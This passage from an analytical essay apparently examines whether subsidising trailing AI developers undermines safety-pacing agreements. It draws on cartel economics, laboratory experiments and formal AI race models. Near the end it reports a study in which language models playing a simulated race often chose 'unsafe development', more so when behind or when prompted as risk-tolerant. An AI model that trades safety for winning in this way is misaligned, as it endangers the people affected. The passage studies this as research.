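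Unequal firms also find it harder to agree on terms. A leader might want a limit that preserves its lead, while a follower might want one that lets it catch up. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, mention the American pasta makers of the 1930s, who failed to fix prices even while the law allowed it. The large firms had much lower costs than the small ones, so no price suited both. But inequality can occasionally help. A dominant member may be willing to cut its own output to hold a group together, as Saudi Arabia has sometimes done in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation.

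### Who would join

A firm may also prefer to stay out of an agreement and let the others hold back. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are bad at providing things that benefit all their members. Each member gets only a small share of the benefit from its own contribution, and the others barely notice if it contributes nothing.

In 1973 the game theorist Reinhard Selten estimated that four firms are few and six are many, with five as the dividing line between small and large groups. A simplified calculation shows why, using the earlier market in which a cartel of all firms earns 36 and assuming that members can make binding promises about their output. A firm that stays out while the others cut back earns 9, however many others there are. If it joins, it gets an equal share of 36, which is 12 with three firms, 9 with four, 7.2 with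 five and 6 with six. With five or more firms, each would therefore earn more as the one that stays out.

Countries have the additional difficulty that no higher authority can enforce their treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyses treaties that members keep only because it is in their own interest. In both of its models, such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. Many countries may join a treaty, but generally only when there is little to gain from it.

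A simpler example than Barrett's shows how this can happen. Suppose there are ten developers, and that holding back costs a developer 10 but gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 4. If all ten held back, each would be better off by 30, but only three will. Two developers would get 8 each at a cost of 10, so they wouldn't hold back. Three would get 12 each, a net gain of 2, and none would leave because the other two would then stop. A fourth wouldn't join because it already gets 12 without holding back, and would net only 6 as a member. If the benefit is 1.2 instead of 4, nine developers join, but each member's net gain is just 0.8.

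In this example, the number of developers that join depends on the payoffs, not on how many developers exist. If there were only three developers, all of them would join. A subsidised fourth would stay out. The original three would keep to the agreement but would no longer control all of frontier development. With other payoffs, full cooperation can fail among three parties or succeed among two hundred.

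These models only partly fit the history of treaties. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had just four members, as a success. But Osmani and Tol point out that such models cannot explain large treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That treaty also penalises countries that don't join by restricting trade with them. Large groups can evidently cooperate on something important if they change the payoffs.

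### Laboratory markets

Economists have tested the effect of the number of firms by having volunteers run imaginary ones. Each participant chooses how much to produce each round and earns money according to the firm's profits. The experimenters compare total output with the low level that would maximise joint profit and the higher level that results when each firm maximises only its own.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, ran such markets with two, three, four and five firms. They found some collusion between two firms and none among four or five. Four firms were a small group in Selten's model but too many to collude in these markets, though only Selten's firms could make binding agreements.

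Later experiments have mostly had the same result. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* summarises several of them. Waichman and colleagues (2014) saw collusion more often with two firms than with three, although the difference was not significant when the participants were managers. In an experiment by Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), output was more collusive with four firms than with six, and more collusive still with two.

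More time doesn't seem to help larger groups hold back. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran their markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs of firms slowly learned to collude, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive. Average output in the four-firm markets stayed above the level that self-interested firms would choose.

The participants in all these experiments could not talk to one another, whereas developers negotiating a safety agreement can. In an earlier experiment, Fonseca and Normann (2012) compared markets with and without communication. Talking raised profits for every number of firms, and it helped most in medium-sized groups. Pairs often colluded without talking, and the largest groups still found it hard to sustain collusion when they could talk. Some groups went on colluding after they could no longer communicate.

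The effect of numbers also depends on the form of punishment. Roux and Thöni (2015) found the usual pattern, with larger groups colluding less, when participants could punish a cheat only by raising their own output, which hurts everyone. When participants could penalise a particular firm, larger groups also managed to collude. This suggests that a fine or a cut in chip supplies aimed at one developer would keep more parties in a pacing agreement than a threat by all the others to resume racing.

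### Real cartels

The historical record is much less discouraging for large groups than the experiments without communication are. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed studies of hundreds of cartels and found that the average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across studies. Many collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades.

Studies of cartels have found no clear relationship between the number of members and how long a cartel lasts. In one American sample, 52% of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the 28 larger ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that larger cartels end sooner. Another American study found that cartels with more members lasted longer. Three studies found that cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market, so leaving a producer out may weaken a cartel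 more than including it would.

Large cartels usually survived because they had an organisation to run them. Among the international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, an industry association or a government played a key part in organising every one with more than about six members. Swedish brewers, for example, negotiated for a decade with little success, formed a better-organised cartel in 1894 and then, with a stronger association, formed one in 1906 that lasted fifty years. Between 23 and 193 breweries took part. American brewers in the 1930s, with at least 550 participants, had a price war in every year studied.

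Organisation also made punishment less destructive. Members of the citric acid cartel of the 1990s exchanged monthly sales figures, and a company that had exceeded its quota had to buy from one that had fallen short. The American sugar refiners' institute worked rather like a court, where a firm accused of cheating could defend itself. In these industries, a breach led to a correction, whereas the repeated-game formulas assume that it ends cooperation.

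Secret cheating has been a less common cause of cartel collapse than Stigler expected. Levenstein and Suslow studied about fifty episodes of collusion in 19 industries. Entry by new firms was the main cause of collapse in just over a third of the episodes and bargaining problems in about a quarter, while cheating ended only three. In four statistical samples of international cartels, between 24% and 59% of collapses are attributed to cheating and disagreement combined, so the samples don't show how many were due to cheating alone.

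The importance of bargaining makes the second premise more plausible, though not for Stigler's reason. When a newcomer wants to join a cartel, the members have to divide the market again. If they fail to agree on new quotas and the cartel collapses, Levenstein and Suslow classify the cause as a bargaining problem rather than entry. Newcomers may therefore have caused more of the collapses than the one-third figure suggests.

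This record is seriously biased because researchers know only about cartels that left documents or that authorities caught, and large cartels may be easier to catch. Small groups may not need a cartel, since two or three firms can sometimes keep prices high by watching each other, without ever discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) reports that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very unequal size, whereas studies of tacit collusion point to very small groups of similar firms.

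Garrod and Olczak (2017) argue in *Explicit vs tacit collusion* that a few similar firms do well enough without an illegal agreement that making one isn't worth the risk of a penalty. Fonseca and colleagues argue that anything that makes collusion easier helps firms with or without a formal cartel, so an observer can't use it to predict which they will choose. Six-member cartels are common partly because groups of that size need an explicit agreement. The same may be true of safety. Two or three leading developers might be able to keep a safety norm by watching one another, whereas eight would need a written agreement and somebody to run it.

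Members' finances also affect their patience. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied what ends modern international cartels. They later reported that market interest rates had mattered little, but that a cartel was more likely to break up when its members were financially weak. A firm that may not survive the year has little reason to protect profits in later years. A subsidy could therefore make a struggling developer a more reliable partner, but it could also make the developer harder to punish if the government covers its losses.

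### Sharing a hazard instead of a profit

When developers prevent a catastrophe, all of them are safer, however many there are. A cartel's profit, by contrast, is divided among its members, so a new member leaves less for everyone else. Askell and colleagues list a shared downside, such as a catastrophe that would harm every developer, among five factors that make cooperation easier. The others are trust, large shared gains, small losses for a party that cooperates alone and small gains for one that defects alone.

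A small change to the repeated game shows how much this matters. Suppose racing earns a developer *g*, and each developer that races imposes an expected harm *h* on every developer, itself included. If everyone holds back, each gets 0. A lone defector gets *g* − *h*, and if all *N* race, each gets *g* − *Nh*. When *g* is larger than *h* but smaller than *Nh*, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat to end the agreement deters defection if

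δ ≥ (*g* − *h*)/((*N* − 1)*h*).

With *g* = 2 and *h* = 1, the threshold is 0.50 for three developers, 0.20 for six and 0.14 for eight. It falls as the number of developers grows because a race among eight is worse for all of them than a race among three. In a cartel, the threshold rises with the number of members, so cartel thresholds don't apply to an agreement meant to avoid a shared danger.

But the threat also becomes harder to believe. To punish one defector, the other seven would have to start a race that they consider dangerous, and they would be better off forgiving the breach. A developer that foresees this may defect anyway. One of Barrett's models requires that the parties would not want to renegotiate once a punishment was due, and there, too, treaties among many countries achieve little. So having more parties can still weaken a safety agreement, because it makes punishment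 less credible rather than because it divides a profit among more developers. Penalties aimed only at the defector would avoid much of the problem, because they don't require the others to endanger themselves.

Most pacing agreements would mix the two cases. Developers that slow down reduce a common risk, but they also lose revenue to those that don't. A developer that thinks the risk is small is in nearly the same position as a member of a price cartel, whatever its partners believe. A subsidised entrant that doubts the danger would therefore harm an agreement more than one that shares the others' fears.

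### Open monitoring and state support

Price-fixers usually have to hide their agreements from the law. Developers coordinating on safety can often meet openly, publish what they have agreed and hire auditors, although antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree on. The laboratory results for firms that can't communicate are therefore a poor guide to safety talks, and the record of cartels with strong trade associations is a better one.

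Open monitoring only works if there is something to observe, however, and an AI developer's progress is harder to measure than a sugar refiner's sales. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are so closely intertwined that inspectors would need intrusive access to military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" rather than a universal treaty. Leading states and companies would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems recognisable. Stigler's problem is likely to be worst for limits on secret research and mildest for standards that apply to released models, which anyone can test.

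A state can also enforce an agreement. American railways repeatedly failed to keep their own price agreements in the nineteenth century, and the commission Congress later created could achieve by law what they had not managed voluntarily. Japanese export cartels, which had their government's active support, lasted ten years on average, longer than those in any other statistical sample Levenstein and Suslow compare. American salt producers had some support from state regulators too, but their cartels still collapsed within a year or two because new producers could enter so easily.

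Governments may also have different goals than companies do. Levenstein and Suslow leave state-run cartels such as OPEC out of their review because governments pursue economic stability and international influence as well as profit. A government that funds a national champion for the sake of independence might refuse a pacing agreement that would raise the champion's profits, or accept one that would lower them.

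Other lessons from cartels apply whether the members share a profit or a danger. Any agreement needs revision as circumstances change, and the more parties there are, the more of them have to consent. Members also look for ways around the rules. The sugar refiners met weekly, partly to close loopholes that members had found in earlier versions of their agreement. AI developers would have at least as many opportunities to get around theirs. If they limited the size of training runs, for example, a member could use more computing power to run its existing models for longer on each problem.

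Enforcement by states also changes who counts as a party. If American law bound every American developer, a sixth one would make an international agreement only slightly harder, because the same government would answer for all six. Subsidising a national champion in a country without a frontier developer would add another government to the negotiation. The United States and China produce nearly all frontier models, so such a subsidy could increase the number of governments that matter from two to three. In the cartel formulas, that increase has the largest effect of any single extra party, at least for the part of an agreement that resembles dividing a market.

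## How helping a follower changes the race between developers

A subsidy can affect the race even if the number of developers stays the same, because it can shorten the leaders' lead. According to the racing half of the third premise, developers race harder when their rivals are closer. Most economic models of AI races give some support to this idea, but in a few, a stronger follower makes the race safer under some conditions.

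### When an extra team raises the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team draws a skill level at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its level of precaution. A high μ therefore makes skill matter more than cutting corners. A second parameter, *e*, measures enmity. It is 1 if a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it doesn't mind who wins.

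Suppose first that the teams know each other's skill. The leader can then raise its precaution level to its lead in skill divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, before the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a precaution level of 0.6 and a disaster risk of 40%. If a subsidy cuts the lead to 0.1, the risk rises to 80%, which is the third premise in its simplest form.

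The effect of an extra team depends on μ and on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a precaution level of μ/(*ne*). When μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four. An extra team raises the risk if μ is less than *e* times the new number of teams. Otherwise, every team still takes full precautions.

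If each team knows only its own skill, an extra team can lower the risk. With *e* at 1, a third team raises the risk when μ is below about 5.1 and lowers it above that. Each team is less careful when it has two rivals instead of one, but the best of three teams is usually more skilled than the best of two, so it can be more careful and still win. At a μ of 8, for example, the risk falls from 2.1% to 1.3%. A third team lowers the risk only where the risk with two teams is already about 5% or less.

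### Subsidising one of two developers

The teams in that model don't buy anything, so it can represent a subsidy only as a gift of skill. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the subsidy itself, as a lower price for computing power. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses an amount *x* for performance and *y* for safety, it produces

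*p* = *B* × *x*ᵝ

*s* = *A* × *y*ᵅ × *p*⁻ᶿ

where *p* is performance and *s* is safety. *B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at each, and β and α measure how fast the results grow with computing. Safety is expressed as odds, so a developer with an *s* of 3 has a three-in-four chance of not causing a disaster. Its chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs everyone.

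The most important parameter is θ, which measures how much performance raises the cost of safety. When a developer doubles its performance without changing its safety spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster stay the same if θ is 0, halve if θ is 1 and fall to a quarter if θ is 2. They double if θ is −1, which might be the case for a product, such as a self-driving car, that people will buy only if it is both capable and safe.

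θ also determines whether cheaper computing for everyone improves safety. With α and β both at 0.5, a developer that doubles its computing for both purposes raises its odds of a safe outcome by 41% if θ is 0 and lowers them by 29% if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical developers all pay less for computing, safety improves only if θ is below α/β, which is 1 in this example.

A catch-up subsidy lowers the price for only one developer. In the main example, one developer is twice as productive as the other at turning computing into performance, and whichever developer receives the subsidy pays half price. If either developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the weaker one is safer. Both developers are willing to spend on safety in this case, but subsidising the stronger one would widen the gap between them and push the weaker one to skimp on safety to keep up.

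When θ is high, subsidising the stronger developer is safer. Safety is then expensive for both developers, and a wider gap between them puts the leader under less competitive pressure, so it can spend more on safety. Subsidising the weaker developer narrows the gap and gives both more reason to spend less on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case in which better performance makes safety harder.

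These results compare two possible recipients, but a government can also subsidise neither. In the same example, subsidising only the stronger developer is best when θ is moderately high, and giving no subsidy is best when θ is very high. When θ is low, the best choice depends on how low it is and on who can cause a disaster. A catch-up subsidy is therefore easiest to defend where performance and safety go together.

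Jensen and colleagues think a high θ is probably more realistic for AI, though they had little data on how safety improves with computing. They also mention evidence for a low θ from a study in which language models trained to be helpful and harmless improved at both at similar rates as they grew. θ may differ between risks. A more capable model may be better at both following a user's instructions and breaking into computer systems, so θ could be low for ordinary errors and high for misuse.

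A very large subsidy to one developer is an exception. As the price the recipient pays for computing approaches zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%, whatever the value of θ. Unless θ is low, safety gets worse at first as the subsidy grows, because the recipient uses its cheaper computing to compete. Once the subsidy is large enough, the other developer can no longer keep up, and the recipient can win easily while using most of its computing for safety.

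This exception is of little use to a government helping a mid-tier developer. The recipient has to get far ahead of every other developer, and current subsidies are much too small for that. Jensen and colleagues also point out that the result holds only if the recipient wants performance solely to win the race. A national champion whose government wants the best possible model for its economy or armed forces would have other reasons to keep improving its model.

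Choosing a careful recipient may not avoid the problem. Suppose the developers differ only in how hard they think safety is to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster. It is then safer to subsidise the one that thinks safety is harder only if they disagree enough. If they disagree only slightly, subsidising the less careful one may do more good.

When developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to subsidise the *less* worried one. A subsidy for the more worried developer makes its rival cut safety to keep up. A subsidy for the less worried developer reduces the pressure on it to cut safety, and the more worried one won't give up much safety to compete. Since this depends on the parameters, a developer's good intentions are not enough to show that subsidising it makes the race safer.

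The model has other limits. Jensen and colleagues solved it on a computer for many combinations of parameters instead of proving the results, and nearly all their examples have two developers. Developers also can't enter or leave the race, so the model can represent cheaper computing for Mistral, but not a subsidy that saves a developer from closing or creates a new one.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

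*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

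A subsidy resembles this experiment if it moves scarce inputs from one developer to another. Advanced chips and experienced researchers are both scarce, so a government that secures them for its national champion may be taking them from another developer. If the subsidy pays for chips that nobody would otherwise have made, the total supply grows, and the result may be different.

The effect of extra resources for each firm depends on the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI when there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an article from the authors' university, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

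Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can put resources into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number of firms, they make it more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. On this view, subsidising an existing follower could reduce risk in a small industry, but a subsidy that adds a firm could push the industry above the critical number. Dziuda also sees a possible role for a cautious public developer.

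Too little competition can be a problem as well. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI systems whose safety is uncertain. Firms may release too early in order to be first, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But they may also wait too long, because each wants to learn from its rivals' experience first. A subsidised entrant could help when firms are waiting too long, but it could make a rush to release worse, especially if it had trained its model on a leader's outputs and so had similar technology.

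### How much danger a developer accepts to save a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to quantify the effect of an extra developer. The model runs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Faster progress is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe at one developer ruins them all.

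Gan defines the hurdle as how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept the delay. Suppose there are *N* equally advanced developers. Arriving a month sooner has two benefits for a developer. The first is getting its profits sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25%.

The second benefit is a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Three evenly matched developers each have a one-in-three chance, and in Gan's calibration a month's head start adds about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 1.5 times a developer's total expected earnings, so the better chance is worth 2.5% of those earnings. With *N* evenly matched developers, the benefit as a share of expected earnings is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

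A developer weighs these benefits against the danger, but it takes account of only part of the danger. In Gan's main version, each developer's research produces 1/*N* of the industry's total hazard. If delaying the whole industry by a month would reduce the total hazard by *V*, a developer that delays alone reduces it by only *V*/*N*. It accepts the delay if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*,

which is the same as

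*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

For three developers, the right side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If they all had to follow a common rule, nobody could get ahead by hurrying, and together they would take account of the whole hazard. They would then accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

The table gives Gan's results for different numbers of developers, along with hurdles calculated from the formulas. In the last column, each developer adds a fixed amount to the total hazard.

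| Developers | Benefit of arriving a month sooner | Hurdle, total hazard fixed | Computing spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe | Hurdle, hazard fixed per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% |

In the main version, a third developer raises the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points and a fourth raises it by six. A fifth makes no difference because the first four are already spending everything they can on capability. An extra one therefore matters most when there are few developers, as in the cartel formulas.

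But the first column of results shows that adding a fourth developer slightly reduces the benefit of arriving a month sooner, from 2.8% to 2.7%. The hurdle rises only because each developer is now responsible for a quarter of the hazard instead of a third, so each takes less account of the danger. This follows from Gan's assumption that the number of developers doesn't change the total hazard at a given level of research.

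If each developer adds its own fixed hazard, that effect disappears. The hurdle peaks at three developers and then falls, so a fourth or fifth can make the others race slightly less. Gan finds that total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five, because more developers are doing dangerous research. This supports worries about subsidised entry, but for a different reason than the third premise gives. The entrant would add danger even if no other developer changed its behaviour.

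Gan assumes that all developers are level, but a subsidised one usually starts behind. Under the same contest formula, if a single leader is twelve months ahead of its only rival and the rival catches up, the leader's hurdle rises from 3.5% to 5.0%. If a third developer closes a twelve-month gap with two level leaders, the leaders' hurdle rises only from 8.0% to 8.3%, because they were already racing each other. Several companies already compete at the frontier, so helping one more to catch up may change their behaviour much less than helping the first challenger to a lone leader would.

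Gan also finds that if every developer published all its findings at once, no one could get ahead, and they would slow down as much as under a common rule. This result gives little support to subsidising only the many mid-tier developers that publish open-weight models, because it depends on the leaders publishing their methods too. A follower that releases the weights of a less capable model doesn't remove any leader's advantage.

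The probabilities in the table illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% for three developers from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would devote half their computing power to capability. When he uses 25% instead, racing is still more dangerous than following a common rule, but the difference falls from 69 percentage points to 21. The model holds safety spending constant, so it cannot show whether a closer rival makes developers cut their safety teams.

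### Waiting for a follower to catch up

In the models so far, developers decide once and can't respond to one another's progress. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's capability.

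Fudenberg and Koh study a strategy in which the follower always races until it draws level with the leader. The leader chooses whether to keep racing or wait. Once the firms are level, both pause until safety research catches up, then advance at its pace. If they are too far ahead of safety research for waiting to be worthwhile, both race instead.

Whether firms can keep to this strategy depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single number, the effective hazard.

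| Effective hazard | What self-interested firms can do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | They can race, but level firms cannot keep to the pace of safety research for good |
| Between the two limits | They can either race or follow the waiting strategy, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | They can follow the waiting strategy, and always racing is no longer in their interest |

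In one example, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range. The leader starts level with safety research and 0.1 ahead of its rival, which is a tenth of what a firm gains in one period at top speed. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader. Waiting is worth less, 0.340, if the rival will keep racing after it catches up, but more, 0.370 by the model's formulas, if both will then slow to the pace of safety research.

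A leader has more reason to wait when its lead is small. By the same formulas, a leader in this example does better by waiting than by racing forever only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a lead of 0.4, it would have to give up its advantage for a long time before the benefits of joint restraint began. A subsidy that cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 could therefore make the leader willing to slow down.

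This is the opposite of the effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a smaller lead means fewer precautions. The results differ because the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can expect a rival that has caught up to stop racing. Frontier developers have also discussed pacing with one another, and a follower might be more willing to join them once it no longer had to catch up. But in the middle range racing is just as stable as restraint, so closing the gap won't get the leader to stop if it expects the follower to keep racing.

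A subsidy would also make less difference when the danger is outside the middle range. When the danger is low, a firm would rather race than slow down permanently, even against an equally advanced rival. When the danger is high enough, the leader benefits from slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. The leader also keeps racing, whatever its rival does, if safety research is far behind.

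The follower's race to catch up is harmless in this model because of a strong assumption that only the most capable system creates danger. A mid-tier developer that released a dangerous model without safeguards could do damage while the leaders waited for it, a possibility that Gan's version with separate hazards allows. The model also includes only two firms. With several followers at different distances behind, the leaders might have to wait for the slowest, or give up and start racing again.

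Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm sees its rival's progress six months late and safety research moves at half of top speed, the rival can secretly race and build a three-month lead before the firm notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, provided the hazard never gets too high, firms can keep to the pace of safety research only if the delay is short enough. A subsidy for a developer that hides its progress could therefore close the visible gap without making restraint any easier. Letting outside evaluators watch internal work would help by shortening the delay.

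### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants, who each played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did.

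The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 points but could lose everything in a final setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The company behind faced no setback, so participants risked a penalty for unsafe choices only if they won or tied.

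Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the rival's previous choice best predicted a participant's next one. The odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times higher after the rival had played unsafe than after both had played safe. Someone who chose unsafe development half the time after both had played safe would choose it about 65% of the time after the rival had played unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both participants had played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by 26%, which would lower a 50% chance to 43%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out how the participant had played in the first round. But after participants had made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimates suggest that those further ahead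 were slightly more likely to make another.

The finding about position also came from an exploratory analysis. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that participants would play safe more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Because the setback hurt only the company that suffered it, the experiment cannot show how people would behave if their choices endangered everyone.

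If the effect of position is real, it slightly favours catch-up subsidies, because a follower that has nearly caught up would have less reason to take risks. But the leader would have lost part of its lead and might take more risks. A better test would give some trailing participants, chosen at random, a free step forward and then observe what both they and the leaders did.

In a follow-up with more players, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models instead of people play the same kind of race in groups of up to five. In groups of three to five, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 19.7% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30.4% when it was in the middle and 33.1% when it was last.

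That fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk, but the pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk. GPT-5-nano then chose unsafe development more often in the lead (63.2% of the time) than in last place (50.2%). A newer model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose it 83.6% of the time even when it was leading and the prompt had no such description. Pham and colleagues found no consistent effect of the number of players.

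The models may not have followed the race well enough for their positions to mean much. In a separate test, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The model results are weak evidence about companies, and they don't make up for the lack of races with more than two players in the human experiment.

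### What the models imply for a subsidy

The models differ mainly in how a leader responds when a follower catches up. The leader races harder if it decides only once, safety is expensive and it has no reason to expect restraint from its rival. It may slow down if it can see the rival's progress and expects the rival to slow down too. The third premise's claim about racing is therefore most plausible for a secretive national champion that challenges a single leader. It is less plausible for an open one that joins several developers already racing, and it could be false for one that would join a pacing agreement once it had caught up.

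| Model | Subsidy that helps an existing follower | Subsidy that adds a developer | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Raises risk if teams know each other's skill, because the leader takes fewer precautions | Usually raises risk, but can lower it if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own | Precautions directly reduce a team's chance of winning |
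| Jensen and colleagues | Better than helping the leader if θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster; worse if θ is high | Not modelled | How much performance raises the cost of safety |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Can lower risk if there are few firms; raises it if there are many | Raises risk when firms share a fixed pool of resources | Speed and safety compete for the same resources |
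| Choi and colleagues | Not modelled | Could correct a lack of entry or encourage premature releases | Firms can learn from their rivals' experience |
| Gan | Makes a lone leader race harder; has little effect on leaders that already have a level rival | Raises total risk in the calibrated cases with up to five developers, but makes the others race harder only under some assumptions | Whether an entrant adds new danger or shares the existing total |
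| Fudenberg and Koh | Can make the leader willing to wait if the danger is moderate and it expects the follower to slow down | Not modelled | Firms can see and respond to each other's progress |

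## How developers outside an agreement limit those inside it

A developer outside a pacing agreement can limit those inside it even if it has little chance of winning the race. While the members go slowly, the gap between them and the outsider shrinks, and the outsider can sell to customers who would have bought the members' next models. It can also release a model with the same abilities as one the members are holding back to study.

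### Cartels and the producers outside them

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms form a cartel and the rest take the cartel's price as given. The outsiders get the higher price without cutting their own output, so if all the firms have the same costs, each outsider earns more than a member.

This doesn't always destroy the cartel. A member that leaves can sell more, but its departure also lowers the price, and the loss may outweigh the gain. D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that with a finite number of identical firms, there is always a cartel that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

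That cartel may be too small to achieve much. In their worked example, demand grows in proportion to the number of firms, and the only stable cartel in an industry of four or more firms has three members. The table compares a cartel of three with full competition, using their demand and cost formulas.

| Firms in the industry | Firms outside the cartel | Rise in price and in members' profits | Rise in outsiders' profits |
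|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 33% | – |
| 4 | 1 | 16% | 35% |
| 6 | 3 | 7% | 14% |
| 10 | 7 | 2% | 5% |

The first outsider halves what the cartel achieves, even though all three members stay. By analogy, a subsidised outsider could make a pacing agreement much less useful without causing any member to leave.

After OPEC raised oil prices in the 1970s, much new production outside its member countries became profitable. Companies expanded production in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico, and OPEC's share of world output fell from about half in 1973 to under a third in 1985. Saudi Arabia cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 4 million to support the price, then abandoned the cuts, and the price roughly halved in 1986. An agreement to restrain AI development could help developers outside it in a similar way, since customers who can't buy a member's next model may buy from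 an outsider instead and so fund its research.

### How long a lead lasts

An oil producer outside OPEC takes sales from its members, but an AI developer outside a pacing agreement can also overtake them. Suppose the members lead an outsider by *L* months. They slow to a fraction *s* of full speed, while the outsider moves at a fraction *f*. After *t* months their lead is *L* + *st* − *ft*, so the outsider catches up after

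*L*/(*f* − *s*) months.

If *f* is no larger than *s*, the outside developer never catches up. A subsidy can shorten the catch-up time by reducing *L*, raising *f* or both. A single large grant of computing time might mainly reduce *L*, while guaranteed annual purchases might mainly raise *f*. The table assumes members move at half speed.

| | *L* | *f* | Months until the outsider catches up | Extra months for safety work |
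|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 12 | 0.8 | 40 | 20 |
| Subsidy raises the outsider's speed | 12 | 1 | 24 | 12 |
| Subsidy halves the gap | 6 | 0.8 | 20 | 10 |
| Subsidy does both | 6 | 1 | 12 | 6 |

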